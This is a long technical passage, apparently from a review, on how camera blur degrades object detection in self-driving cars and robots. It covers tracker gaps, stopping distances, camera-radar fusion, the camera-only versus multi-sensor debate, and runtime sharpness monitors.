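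In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016), Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich compared which features were active in VGG-16, an older classifier, for a sharp photograph and a blurred copy. In the original network, the active features differed at every depth tested. After further training on a mix of sharp and blurred images, they still differed in the early layers but were nearly the same in the last ones. The network had apparently learned to link two different sets of early features to the same object.

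*Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024) reports that strong blur shifted the features of all the blurred objects, as a group, away from those of the sharp ones. A consistent shift should be easier to learn than a random one. The shift is probably more than a change in the overall level of the features, because Sayed and Brostow gained little from adjusting their detector's internal averages.

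A detector can lose much of its accuracy even when blur changes its features only slightly. Pathak and colleagues found that the features of sharp and motion-blurred images stayed largely mixed together on two-dimensional plots, yet the mAP of one detector, GLIP-T, fell from 46.6 to 29.6. Such plots may not show small changes that matter for finding an object.

### Soft edges and the position of the box

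Blur spreads each edge of an object over several pixels, which makes it harder for a detector to place the box accurately. Suppose the box is 2 pixels too large on every side. For the person at 20 metres, whose true box is 50 pixels wide and 170 tall, the IoU is still 0.90. At 100 metres the true box is 10 by 34 pixels and the IoU drops to 0.64, which meets a requirement of 0.5 but not one of 0.75. Some of the drop in detectors' averaged COCO scores may therefore come from loose boxes around people who were detected, which is less serious for a braking system than missing a person.

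Vasiljevic and colleagues found that locating blurred objects is harder to relearn than naming them. They tested a network that labels every pixel with a class, and measured how much its regions overlapped with hand-drawn ones. Defocus with a radius of 8 pixels cut the overlap from 70 to 23 percent, and training on blurred images raised it only to 43 percent. Within 4 pixels of an object's edge, the overlap fell from 56 to 13 percent and recovered to 31 percent. Detection probably falls between this task and classification, because a box needs less precision than a pixel-level outline.

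Blur can also make detectors merge objects. When Pathak and colleagues removed a lot of detail from crowded pictures, detectors sometimes drew one large box around several objects. If two pedestrians share a box, the detector has missed at least one of them.

Fog seems to cause missed objects more than misplaced boxes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that fog made a drone detector miss objects and lowered its scores, but hardly moved the remaining boxes. Symmetrical defocus may have a similar effect, because it softens both sides of an object equally. Motion blur is more likely to move the box, as in the earlier example of the smeared pedestrian.

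### How a lower score becomes a miss

Suppose the detector gives the person at 100 metres a confidence score of 0.62 in the sharp image and 0.45 in the blurred one, and the system's threshold is 0.5. The detector still draws a good box in the blurred image, but the system discards it because the score is too low. If the score for the person at 20 metres falls by the same 0.17, from 0.95 to 0.78, it stays above the threshold and the braking software still receives the box.

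Distant objects often score close to the confidence threshold even without blur. In *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026), many of YOLOv11's correct detections of distant objects scored 0.3 to 0.6. The paper suggests using distance to recover some of them. For instance, a system could accept lower scores for distant objects than for near ones, because a low-scoring box is more likely to be correct at a distance.

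In video, the effect shows up as flicker. *Albireo* (2026) uses the term "detector flicker" for cases where a detector finds an object confidently in one frame but scores it below the threshold in the next, although the object is still visible. It lists motion blur as one of the causes. *LOVON* (2025) describes a legged robot that walked or ran towards a backpack, chair or person while keeping the target in view. When the robot ran, its YOLO detector missed the target in many frames.

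Lowering the score threshold recovers missed objects only if the detector still produces boxes for them, and sometimes it doesn't. *ContextShift* (2026) tested detectors on objects with changed backgrounds. Most objects either kept almost the same high score or had no box that overlapped them enough, so lowering the threshold recovered only some of the misses. Blur may have a different effect because it degrades the appearance of the object itself. In Pezzementi and colleagues' worst cases, the detector still produced a box, but its score was too low to be usable.

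A developer can check which kind of miss is more common by running the detector on blurred images with a very low threshold and counting how many of the missed people it then detects. If it detects most of them, lowering the threshold may help, as long as it doesn't cause too many false alarms. If it detects few, the problem lies earlier in the network or in the image.

### Is the information gone?

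Training should help a network recognize blurred objects if the information that identifies them survives the blur and the network hasn't learned to use it, but training can't recover information that blur has destroyed. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested this by training VGG-16 for three more passes through ImageNet, with blur added to many of the photographs. The table shows the percentage of images for which the correct class was among the network's top five predictions. Blur widths are in pixels, for images whose shorter side is 384 pixels.

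| Test images | Original network | Trained on sharp and defocused | Trained on radius 8 only | Trained on sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Straight motion, length 8 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on a mix of sharp and defocused images recovered 26 of the 30 points lost to the strongest defocus and barely reduced accuracy on sharp images, so the defocused images evidently still contained most of the information needed to recognize objects. The choice of training blur matters, though. Defocus training slightly lowered accuracy on straight motion blur, and a network trained only on heavily blurred images almost stopped recognizing sharp ones.

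Image size also affected how well the original network handled blur. On sharp images, it did equally well whether the shorter side was 256 or 512 pixels, but under the strongest defocus it scored 61.0 percent at the smaller size and 22.5 percent at the larger. Shrinking a picture can't add information, so the larger version must have held information that the network couldn't use. Similarly, in the fog study, a detector trained at 640 pixels missed more small drones when it received images at 1,280 pixels, although those images contained more detail. The test included few very small drones, but it suggests that higher resolution may not help a detector that wasn't trained at that resolution.

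Vasiljevic and colleagues also removed the blur with software that was given the exact blur kernel. The original network then scored 87.0 percent, about the same as the retrained network scored on the blurred images. The software took roughly 4 minutes per image.

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), image classifiers trained only on clean images scored about 20 percent under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. When 10 to 20 percent of the training images were blurred, they scored above 80 percent.

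These results probably overstate what a camera on the road could recover. The researchers blurred finished photographs, so no sensor noise was added after the blur to hide the weakened detail. The main object in most ImageNet photographs is also fairly large, while the pedestrian 100 metres away has much less detail. Still, training on blurred images also recovered much of the lost accuracy in the detectors of Sayed and Brostow and of Jakab and colleagues. Lack of such training is therefore the more likely cause of a miss when the blur is slight and the object is of moderate size, though lost information probably matters more for very small objects.

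### People and networks on the same blurred pictures

If a person can recognize an object in a blurred picture, the picture still contains enough information to identify it. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people and three networks to sort pictures of dogs into ten breeds under Gaussian blur with standard deviations of 2 to 10 pixels. They showed each picture at its blurriest first, so that nobody could rely on memory of a sharper version. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, but people did much better on blurred ones, even after the networks had trained on blur. The networks also made different mistakes from people, and before that training they put most strongly distorted pictures into one or two breeds.

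Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that people did better than standard networks on blurred images, but that networks trained from scratch on one kind of distortion beat people by a wide margin on that distortion.

The difference probably comes from the experiments' designs. Dodge and Karam trained their networks on only 250 pictures and let people take as long as they liked, with example photographs of each breed on the screen. Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs on about a fifth of ImageNet and showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Telling dog breeds apart also depends on finer detail than telling a dog from a truck. A network with enough suitable training can therefore do better than a person who gets only a glance, but neither experiment tested how well people or networks find a small pedestrian in a street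 scene.

Training networks on one distortion often did not help them with another. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a mix of eight distortions and tested them on a kind of noise they had left out. Accuracy was only 11 to 14 percent, compared with about 6 percent for guessing, even though the training set included a similar-looking noise. Vasiljevic and colleagues found better transfer between defocus and camera shake, so different blurs may have more in common than different kinds of noise. People cope with unfamiliar distortions much more easily, which may be why a network trained on other distortions can miss a blurred object that a person easily sees.

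### Transformers and foundation models

The classifiers in these comparisons are old, and newer networks handle blur better, though they still lose accuracy. GLEE, one of the open-vocabulary detectors that Pathak and colleagues tested, has versions with different backbones but otherwise similar training. Under motion blur on COCO, the ResNet-50 version fell from 53.7 to 31.2 mAP, keeping 58 percent of its accuracy. Two versions with large transformer backbones kept 71 and 73 percent.

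Model size alone is a poor guide to robustness. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* found no simple relationship between the two. Pathak and colleagues found a strong overall correlation, but among large transformers the number of layers seemed to matter more than size. Two backbones with 24 blocks each were about equally robust, although one was 50% larger.

Pathak and colleagues rewrote the text given to GLIP to mention that the picture was low in resolution, but this did little to make up for the detail lost to blur. Adding small trainable parts to the image backbone helped somewhat more. Trained on ordinary photographs, these parts raised GLIP-T's average precision from 12.0 to 13.2 on a collection of faces that includes many blurred ones. Retraining the whole detector on the same photographs lowered it to 10.9, and neither score is good enough for a safety system.

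Foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets for many uses, show similar limits. *REOBench* (2025) tested such models on aerial and satellite images. The detection score of one model, SatMAE, fell from 62.3 to 55.4 under Gaussian blur and to 56.9 under motion blur. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), a study of classifying cells in microscope images, transformers were the most accurate on both sharp and blurred images, but their accuracy also fell fastest as blur increased. Large pretrained models were not fundamentally more resistant to blur than small convolutional networks. Replacing an old detector with a newer one may therefore reduce misses at every level of blur, but performance may still fall steeply when the camera goes out of focus.

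## From a missed object to a collision

A missed detection in a single frame seldom causes a crash, because other parts of the vehicle can compensate. A tracker keeps a record of objects detected in earlier frames, and another sensor may detect what the camera missed. The planner, the software that chooses the car's speed and path, may not have needed to react to the object. Blur becomes dangerous when the detector misses the same object in many frames in a row, or finds it too late for braking to help.

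### What a tracker can bridge

A tracker stores each object's position and speed, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and looks for a new box nearby. If it finds none, it keeps the object at the predicted position for a while. The planner works from these records, so a gap of one or two frames usually doesn't affect it. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) used a tracker that accepts a new box within 2 metres of the prediction and deletes an object after one second without a match.

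In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many missed detections it takes to cause a crash. In their example, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. The planner then stops braking and may even speed up. In the worst case, this happens 19.65 metres from the stopped car, and after 0.48 seconds even emergency braking can't prevent a collision. Those 0.48 seconds add another five frames, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. The calculation assumes emergency braking of only 2.86 m/s², so the margin would be larger for a car with better brakes. The detector in the study used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same frame counts to a 2D object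 detector.

If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second stops during a nine-frame gap in detections, the tracker's predicted position ends up 1.35 metres from the real one. A tracker also can't follow an object that the detector has not yet found. *Failing to Learn* (2017) gives the example of a car pulling out of a driveway, where the collision may already have happened if the detector first reports the car ten frames late.

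*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested how gaps in detection affect Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light while the researchers hid that vehicle from it for random periods. Collisions fell as the share of frames in which Apollo detected the vehicle rose to about 75 percent, but further increases did not reduce them. The length of the longest gap mattered much more. Apollo could avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle in only a small share of frames, provided every gap was short.

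A pedestrian crossing the road was an exception. Apollo received the pedestrian's position in every frame, but the tracker often treated the person as a new object. Without a history of the pedestrian's movement, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that their paths would cross. Apollo failed to brake when the tracker made this error in about half the frames. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this failure with the fatal 2018 collision between an experimental self-driving car and a pedestrian. Blur that makes detections flicker could have a similar effect if it repeatedly breaks the track.

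The consequences also depend on where the missed object is. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed imaginary objects around a car and checked whether each would change the planner's action. For a simple braking controller, only objects in a stretch of the car's own path mattered, and none did if the car was already braking hard. Their system re-examined only the important parts of the image at higher resolution. It chose the same action as a full high-resolution detector in about 98 percent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. This wouldn't help if blur made the high-resolution detector miss a person too.

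One missed detection at a bad moment can contribute to a crash. Sadeghi and colleagues first adjusted their simulated driving system until 100 random samples of typical detection errors caused no collisions in any of their scenarios. They then used a computer search to look for combinations of errors that would cause one. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres led to a collision. Small random changes to the errors often prevented the crash, so such combinations are probably rare, but even a detector that scores very well can produce them.

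### Why misses come in runs

The chance of a long gap is easy to underestimate. Suppose the image is blurred 1 percent of the time, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 80 percent of blurred frames and 2 percent of sharp ones. The average miss rate is

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0278, or 2.78 percent.

If every frame were independent, the chance of three misses in a row would be 0.0278³, or about 1 in 46,500. But blur often lasts longer than three frames. If all three frames are either blurred or sharp, the chance is

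0.01 × 0.80³ + 0.99 × 0.02³ = 0.0051, or about 1 in 195.

That is about 240 times as likely. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 135 billion for the nine misses that would make Salay and colleagues' tracker drop an object.

The size of the effect depends on how long the blur lasts. A bump in the road may blur one or two frames, and a tracker can keep following the object through them. Turning a corner can blur the image for seconds, and a lens that has moved out of focus can blur every frame of every drive. Misses also cluster without blur, because a detector that fails on an unusual vehicle in one frame will probably fail on it in the next.

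Salay and colleagues' lidar detector missed about 5 percent of the cars ahead in uncrowded scenes. They used a rate of 6.7 percent to allow for sampling error. Assuming that misses were independent, they calculated a chance of about 1 in 87,000 of missing a car in at least 14 of 55 frames. They acknowledge that this assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones. In the extreme case, where all the misses involve cars that the detector misses in every frame, the chance would be 6.7 percent, nearly 6,000 times as high. Developers therefore need to use video to measure how long detection gaps last, because a miss rate from separate photographs can't show this.

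### What a late detection costs

A car needs room to stop. If it travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a constant rate a,

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car covers 14 metres before it starts to brake and 55 metres while braking, or 69 metres in total. If it detects a stationary object too late but still has time to start braking, it hits the object at

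impact speed = √(2a × (stopping distance − detection distance))

| Distance at first detection | Result at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| 100 m | stops with 31 m to spare |
| 60 m | hits the object at 40 km/h |
| 50 m | hits the object at 59 km/h |
| 40 m | hits the object at 73 km/h |

Blur that cuts the detection range from 100 to 50 metres therefore turns a comfortable stop into a serious collision. The car is only 9 metres short of its stopping distance but still hits at 40 km/h, because a car braking at a constant rate loses more speed per metre as it slows. At 50 km/h the same car needs only 21 metres to stop, so it would still stop in time with the same blur. In Pandey and colleagues' defocus experiment, detectors worked well up to 40 metres. A car with these brakes could stop within that range from about 73 km/h.

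Reaction time and road surface also affect the outcome. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for self-driving cars tested in California. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the car that detects an object at 50 metres hits it at 74 km/h instead of 59. They also calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. Their test, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires a perception system to recognize a stop sign with enough confidence while the car still has room to stop.

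Blur can add to the delay even when the object is within range. If the detector misses a person in 80 percent of frames, the first detection takes five frames on average. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. Many trackers also wait for several detections before they accept a new object, to filter out false alarms. If a tracker required three in a row, the average wait would be about 155 frames, compared with about three frames at a miss rate of 2 percent. In practice, the person would become easier to detect as the car got closer, but by then the car could have covered much of the distance it needed to stop.

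### Tests of whole driving systems

Tests of complete driving systems show whether image damage changes how a car drives. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) altered the camera images of DAVE-2, a network that converts an image directly into steering and throttle commands. They used ten roads in each of two simulators and applied each alteration at five strengths. The highest strength was just below the point where the researchers could no longer understand the scene. The table shows how often the car completed the road.

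| Image alteration | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 94% | 94% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 94% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% |

Blur did little harm here compared with some other alterations. Each figure for an altered image comes from 50 drives, so a 94 percent success rate means three failures, and small differences mean little. But even when the car completed a drive, it did not always drive well. Under motion blur in the Udacity simulator, a measure of side-to-side movement on completed drives rose from 2.8 to 46 percent.

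These results provide little evidence about pedestrians. DAVE-2 has no object detector, and its task was to stay in its lane at a suitable speed. Road edges are long and fairly easy to see through blur, unlike a distant person.

Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated drives, described earlier, included 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians in the town. Across the camera faults, most collisions happened in turns, and the car could usually avoid a vehicle directly ahead. Some drives failed without a crash because the car stopped and never started again. Even with a completely black image, the car finished some straight routes because nothing was in its way. The share of completed drives can therefore make a driving system look safer than it is.

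A car with a poor view should slow down, but a driving network may not. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) examined scenes in which such a network planned a path that led to a collision only after its camera images had been degraded. In fog, 90 percent of these plans covered more distance than the plan for the clear image, by an average of 4.8 metres over five seconds. Glare, rain and a blocked view gave similar results. Choosing only scenes with collisions probably exaggerates the effect, since a plan that goes too far is more likely to hit something. The comparison doesn't include blur, but a car could also fail to slow down if the detector misses a pedestrian and the planner treats the road as empty.

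### A blurred camera beside a working radar

Radar and lidar don't depend on the camera's focus, so they can in principle detect what a blurred camera misses. Combining data from several kinds of sensor is called sensor fusion. If a blurred camera misses 80 percent of objects and a lidar independently misses 5 percent, both miss the same object only 4 percent of the time. This works only if the lidar can report an object on its own. If the software first looks for objects in the camera image and uses the other sensor only to refine them, it still misses at least 80 percent. Letting either sensor report an object also means that the car receives false alarms from both.

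In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RADIANT and CRN, two detectors that combine camera and radar data. They blurred the front camera's images in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and left the radar data unchanged. They treated the blur as a deliberate attack, but dirt or poor focus can produce similar images. The table gives the mAP in percent.

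| Front camera image | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 36.3 | 47.3 |
| Gaussian blur, 15-pixel kernel | 33.6 | 44.2 |
| Gaussian blur, 45-pixel kernel | 27.7 | 36.2 |
| Gaussian blur, 75-pixel kernel | 27.2 | 35.3 |
| Vertical motion blur, 20-pixel kernel | 29.0 | 40.7 |
| Vertical motion blur, 80-pixel kernel | 27.2 | 35.4 |

The drop of about 25 percent under the strongest blur probably understates the problem, because only one of the six cameras on the nuScenes cars, the front one, was blurred. Several kinds of strong blur produced almost the same final score, which suggests that the detectors had lost nearly everything in the front camera's view and that the remaining score came from the other cameras. If so, the mildest Gaussian blur removed between a quarter and a third of what the front camera contributed. This estimate is rough because average precision doesn't divide neatly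 between cameras. If the researchers used the common default setting for a 15-pixel kernel, the blur's standard deviation was about 2.6 pixels, which would leave nearby vehicles easy for a person to recognize.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak protection to how these systems use radar. Such detectors commonly find possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. When blur causes the first step to miss an object, the software also discards the radar points that could have revealed it. Consistent with this explanation, deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered each detector's mAP by less than two points. These two detectors therefore rely little on radar, and a different design might get much more from it.

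The radar also failed to protect systems that estimate distance. Under the mildest Gaussian blur, one such system's average error almost doubled, and another's rose by about a fifth. A planner that receives a wrong distance may brake too late even if the detector has found the object.

Extra sensors can help when the software uses them well. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests two versions of a driving model, one that combines several kinds of input and one that uses only cameras. Under medium motion blur, the combined version's planned paths led to a collision in 0.15 percent of cases, compared with 0.22 percent for the camera-only version. The combined version's rate on clean images was 0.14 percent. Part of the gap between the versions may also exist on clean images, and the rates are so low that a few cases could change the comparison.

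### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Developers disagree about whether a self-driving car needs more than cameras. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several kinds of sensor. *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), an article critical of Tesla, lists eight cameras on Tesla's robotaxis. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

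Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "fool's errand", according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). Supporters of the camera-only approach point out that people drive mainly by sight and that a car needs cameras anyway to read signs and traffic lights. Cheaper hardware also lets a company put its system in millions of cars and collect examples of rare situations, possibly including blurred images, which are valuable for training, as discussed in earlier sections. Data from extra sensors can also conflict with data from the cameras, and the software then has to select which to use.

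Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before a car can drive with nobody at the wheel, according to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*. Cameras provide detailed colour images, lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions, and radar measures speed directly. Waymo starts with more hardware and removes what it can do without. Its latest system has 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar than the previous one.

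Waymo has the stronger operating record. It bases its case on more than 200 million miles of driving and runs about 4,000 robotaxis, according to 中财网's *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (2026). Eastland put Tesla's test fleet at about 40 robotaxis in June 2026, about 20 of them without a safety driver. Waymo's record shows that cars with several kinds of sensor can work at scale, but it doesn't prove that cameras alone can't. The companies also differ in other ways, such as Waymo's use of detailed maps. Weißenberg adds that neither side's vehicles reliably recognize unusual situations.

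The argument for using different kinds of sensors is strongest when one cause blurs all the cameras at once. If a single lens is out of focus, a neighbouring camera with an overlapping view may still capture the pedestrian clearly. But darkness can lengthen every camera's exposure, and a sudden change in temperature can fog several lenses together. A camera-only car then has to detect that its view is poor and slow down, and US regulators are investigating how well Tesla's software does this. A car with lidar may still brake for the pedestrian if the lidar detects them and can trigger the brakes without confirmation from a camera. A developer can test this by blurring every camera in a test car and driving it towards a dummy.

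## Detecting a degraded image while the system is running

A degradation monitor detects poor camera images while the car is driving. It estimates the sharpness of each frame and triggers a response, such as a warning or a lower speed, when the estimate falls below a limit. Estimating sharpness is difficult because the monitor has no sharp copy of the scene for comparison.

### Sharpness from a single frame

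The variance of the Laplacian is a common and very fast measure of sharpness. For each pixel, the software adds the brightness of the four neighbouring pixels and subtracts four times the pixel's own brightness. The result is zero where the brightness is constant or changes steadily, and large where it changes abruptly, as at a sharp edge. If these results vary widely across the frame, the frame contains many sharp edges.

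Suppose a frame 100 pixels wide shows a single vertical edge, where the brightness jumps from 50 to 150. In each row the Laplacian is +100 on one side of the edge, −100 on the other and 0 elsewhere, so its variance is 2 × 100² / 100 = 200. Horizontal motion blur over 4 pixels turns the jump into a ramp of 50, 75, 100, 125, 150. The Laplacian is then +25 at the bottom of the ramp and −25 at the top, and the variance drops to 12.5, so a variance threshold of 150 would separate the two frames.

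The same limit fails on other frames, because the variance depends on the scene as well as the blur.

| Frame | Variance | Result with a limit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 200 | accepted |
| Same edge, blurred over 4 pixels | 12.5 | rejected |
| Sharp edge with half the contrast | 50 | rejected |
| Smooth, evenly lit wall, in focus | 0 | rejected |
| Blurred edge with sensor noise of 3 brightness levels | 192.5 | accepted |

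The wall has no edges, so a perfectly focused picture of it gets the same reading as a badly blurred one. A car that stops behind a plain white truck could trigger this false alarm. The noisy frame causes a more dangerous error because the noise hides the blur. Random noise with a standard deviation of n adds 20n² to the variance, where 20 is the sum of the squares of the five weights (4² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²). Noise of 3 levels therefore adds 180. This error is most likely at night because darkness brings both long exposures and noise.

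A monitor can avoid some false alarms by measuring sharpness only in the parts of a frame that contain strong edges. If it finds none, it should report the frame's sharpness as unknown, since a blank patch looks the same in or out of focus.

### Trained estimators and noise

A neural network can learn to estimate blur from many kinds of scene. Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023) trained one in *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*. It takes patches of 192 by 192 pixels and estimates how much contrast remains at eight levels of detail, horizontally and vertically. This measure is called the modulation transfer function (MTF). The researchers compared the network with two older methods that first reconstruct the blur kernel.

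The network's estimates of defocus were off by at most 5.3 percentage points of contrast. For straight motion blur, the error was between 3 and 16 points, and for irregular motion it reached 25. The older methods often did better on medium-sized motion blur, but they took about 13 seconds per patch, while the network took 0.24 seconds for a batch of four. One of the older methods also did noticeably worse on simulated village scenes, which the researchers attributed to a lack of strong horizontal edges.

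Slight motion blur was hard to measure. On Udacity, a collection of real driving photographs, the network's error was 16.2 points for streaks of 3 pixels. Part of this error probably comes from real blur, because the researchers found that many of the photographs already had slight motion blur in the direction of travel. This is also a problem for developers, who need sharp reference images to calibrate a monitor and may not have them.

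Noise also made the network underestimate blur. For defocus kernels at least 7 pixels wide, sensor noise of 10 brightness levels raised its error from below 2 points to between 50 and 71, because the network did not distinguish the noise from fine detail and reported almost no blur. Wischow and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the noise first and accepting the blur estimate only if the noise is low.

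One proposed way to recover the blur estimate from a noisy frame is to blur the frame a little more with a known filter, which suppresses the noise, and estimate the MTF of the result. Because the MTFs of successive blurs multiply, the software can then divide by the filter's MTF to get the MTF of the original blur.

### Setting the limit

A sharpness reading is useful only if the developer knows how sharpness affects detection. Wischow and colleagues added controlled amounts of blur and noise to labelled images, ran detectors on them and recorded the average precision at each estimated level. The table gives their results for straight motion blur at the lowest noise level. The MTF values are for fairly coarse detail, at 0.1 cycles per pixel.

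| Estimated MTF | YOLOv4, cars | Faster R-CNN, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26.9 | 33.9 |
| 0.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| 0.8 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.7 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| 0.6 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.7 | 15.8 |
| 0.4 | 18.4 | 9.3 |

A developer who wants to keep at least three-quarters of the accuracy on sharp images could let the monitor accept frames with an MTF as low as 0.5 for cars, but would have to set the limit at 0.9 for pedestrians, so one limit clearly won't suit both. The two columns come from different detectors, so they don't show whether the difference is due to the detector or the kind of object.

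A limit of 0.9 is also hard to enforce. If the estimate is often wrong by 10 points, the monitor will reject many sharp frames and accept some that are too blurred. This may be the main obstacle to monitoring slight blur, because pedestrian detection had already lost almost a quarter of its accuracy at a level of blur that the estimator could barely distinguish from no blur.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because blur is rare. If 1 percent of frames are blurred, and the monitor flags 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the sharp ones, about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Requiring several flagged frames in a row removes isolated errors but delays the response. It also doesn't prevent false alarms that last for many frames, which may occur when a car spends ten seconds beside a blank wall and the lack of detail is mistaken for blur.

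### Why the detector's own confidence is a poor alarm

The detector's confidence scores can't reveal a person it has missed, because that person has no score. An empty road and a road full of undetected pedestrians both produce an empty list of boxes. Watching for a drop in scores as the image gets worse is therefore not an adequate substitute for a separate monitor, although it would be simpler.

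The average confidence score can rise when blur makes the detector miss a person. Suppose the detector finds three people in a sharp frame, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.55, which average 0.77. Blur lowers the scores to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the system discards the third box, and the remaining two scores average 0.82.

Detection scores below the threshold still provide some information, and so does a tracker. If a pedestrian who was clearly visible a moment ago has no box in the next few frames, something is probably wrong with the image or the detector. But a tracker can only reveal this for objects the detector has already found, so it can't show that the detector missed a person who stepped into view after the blur began. A monitor that measures the image itself doesn't depend on what the detector found.

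### Dropping blurred frames

Once a monitor has flagged a frame, the simplest response is to discard the frame. The walking robot in *LOVON*, whose detector often lost its target when the robot ran, replaces a frame with the last clear one if the variance of its Laplacian is below 150. The software also smooths the detector's output over several frames.

The researchers chose the limit from runs at 0.3 to 0.7 metres per second, with about 15 camera frames a second. Filtering alone raised the share of usable frames by about 15 percent, and filtering with smoothing raised it by 25 percent. Some of that gain is probably automatic, since the filter fills each gap with a copy of a good frame.

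The time the robot needed to find and reach its target is a better test.

| Target | 4 m away, without → with filter | 6 m away, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 45.9 → 22.3 s | 83.1 → 32.6 s |
| Chair | 26.3 → 21.7 s | 45.3 → 30.6 s |
| Person | 17.7 → 17.5 s | 26.2 → 26.5 s |

The filter helped a lot with the backpack, which the detector easily lost, but made no real difference with the person, whom the detector found easily. From 6 metres away, the robot had to start searching for the backpack more than twice on average without the filter, but only once with it.

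This response suits a slow robot looking for a stationary bag better than a car. At 15 frames a second, five replaced frames in a row leave the software with a picture a third of a second old. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 4.6 metres in that time, and a child who has just run into the road isn't in the old picture. A low-contrast scene could also make the filter hold on to an old frame for much longer. In a car, it would be safer to discard the frame and report it as missing, so that the tracker relies briefly on its predictions and the planner receives a signal that there is no new information.

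Dropping frames works only if clear ones soon follow. When the blur lasts, the car has to slow down until it can stop within its detector's reduced range. With the brakes and half-second delay assumed in the earlier stopping-distance examples, a detection range of 30 metres allows a speed of about 62 km/h. To set this speed automatically, a monitor would need to be linked to measured detection ranges, since labelling frames as good or bad is not enough.

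### A camera that corrects its own settings

The German Aerospace Center's method reduces blur at its source by shortening the exposure. It makes up for the lost light by raising the ISO gain, which amplifies both the signal and the noise. Cameras already adjust exposure and gain automatically, but usually to reach a target brightness, regardless of how the settings affect detection. Wischow and colleagues instead use the measured detection curves to choose the settings.

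They tested this on a small four-wheeled robot in a dimly lit car park. It drove at a constant speed, with an exposure of 8 milliseconds and a gain of 100. The procedure was as follows:

1. The estimator measured an MTF of 0.57 and almost no noise. By the measured curves, this corresponded to motion blur of about 15 pixels.
2. The software looked up a combination with better car detection and chose an MTF between 0.8 and 0.9, or about 7 pixels of blur.
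3. It divided the exposure time by 15/7, or about 2.14, and multiplied the gain by the same factor to keep the brightness constant.
4. The estimated MTF rose to 0.90, while the noise remained below half a brightness level.

YOLOv4's average precision for cars was 47.54 percent with the original settings and 60.56 percent after the adjustment. It was 26.08 percent with the camera's built-in control, because that control kept lengthening the exposure to brighten the picture without accounting for motion blur.

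Detectors don't always perform best on the sharpest image. In a simulated scene, the team began with a 4-millisecond exposure, which produced only 3 pixels of motion blur but a lot of noise because the gain was high. The method then lengthened the exposure to 16 milliseconds and cut the gain to a quarter. Blur rose to 12 pixels, but noise fell from 20 brightness levels to 5, and the average confidence for the two cars in the scene rose from about 0.25 to about 0.5. A monitor that adjusted the settings only to increase sharpness would have moved them in the wrong direction.

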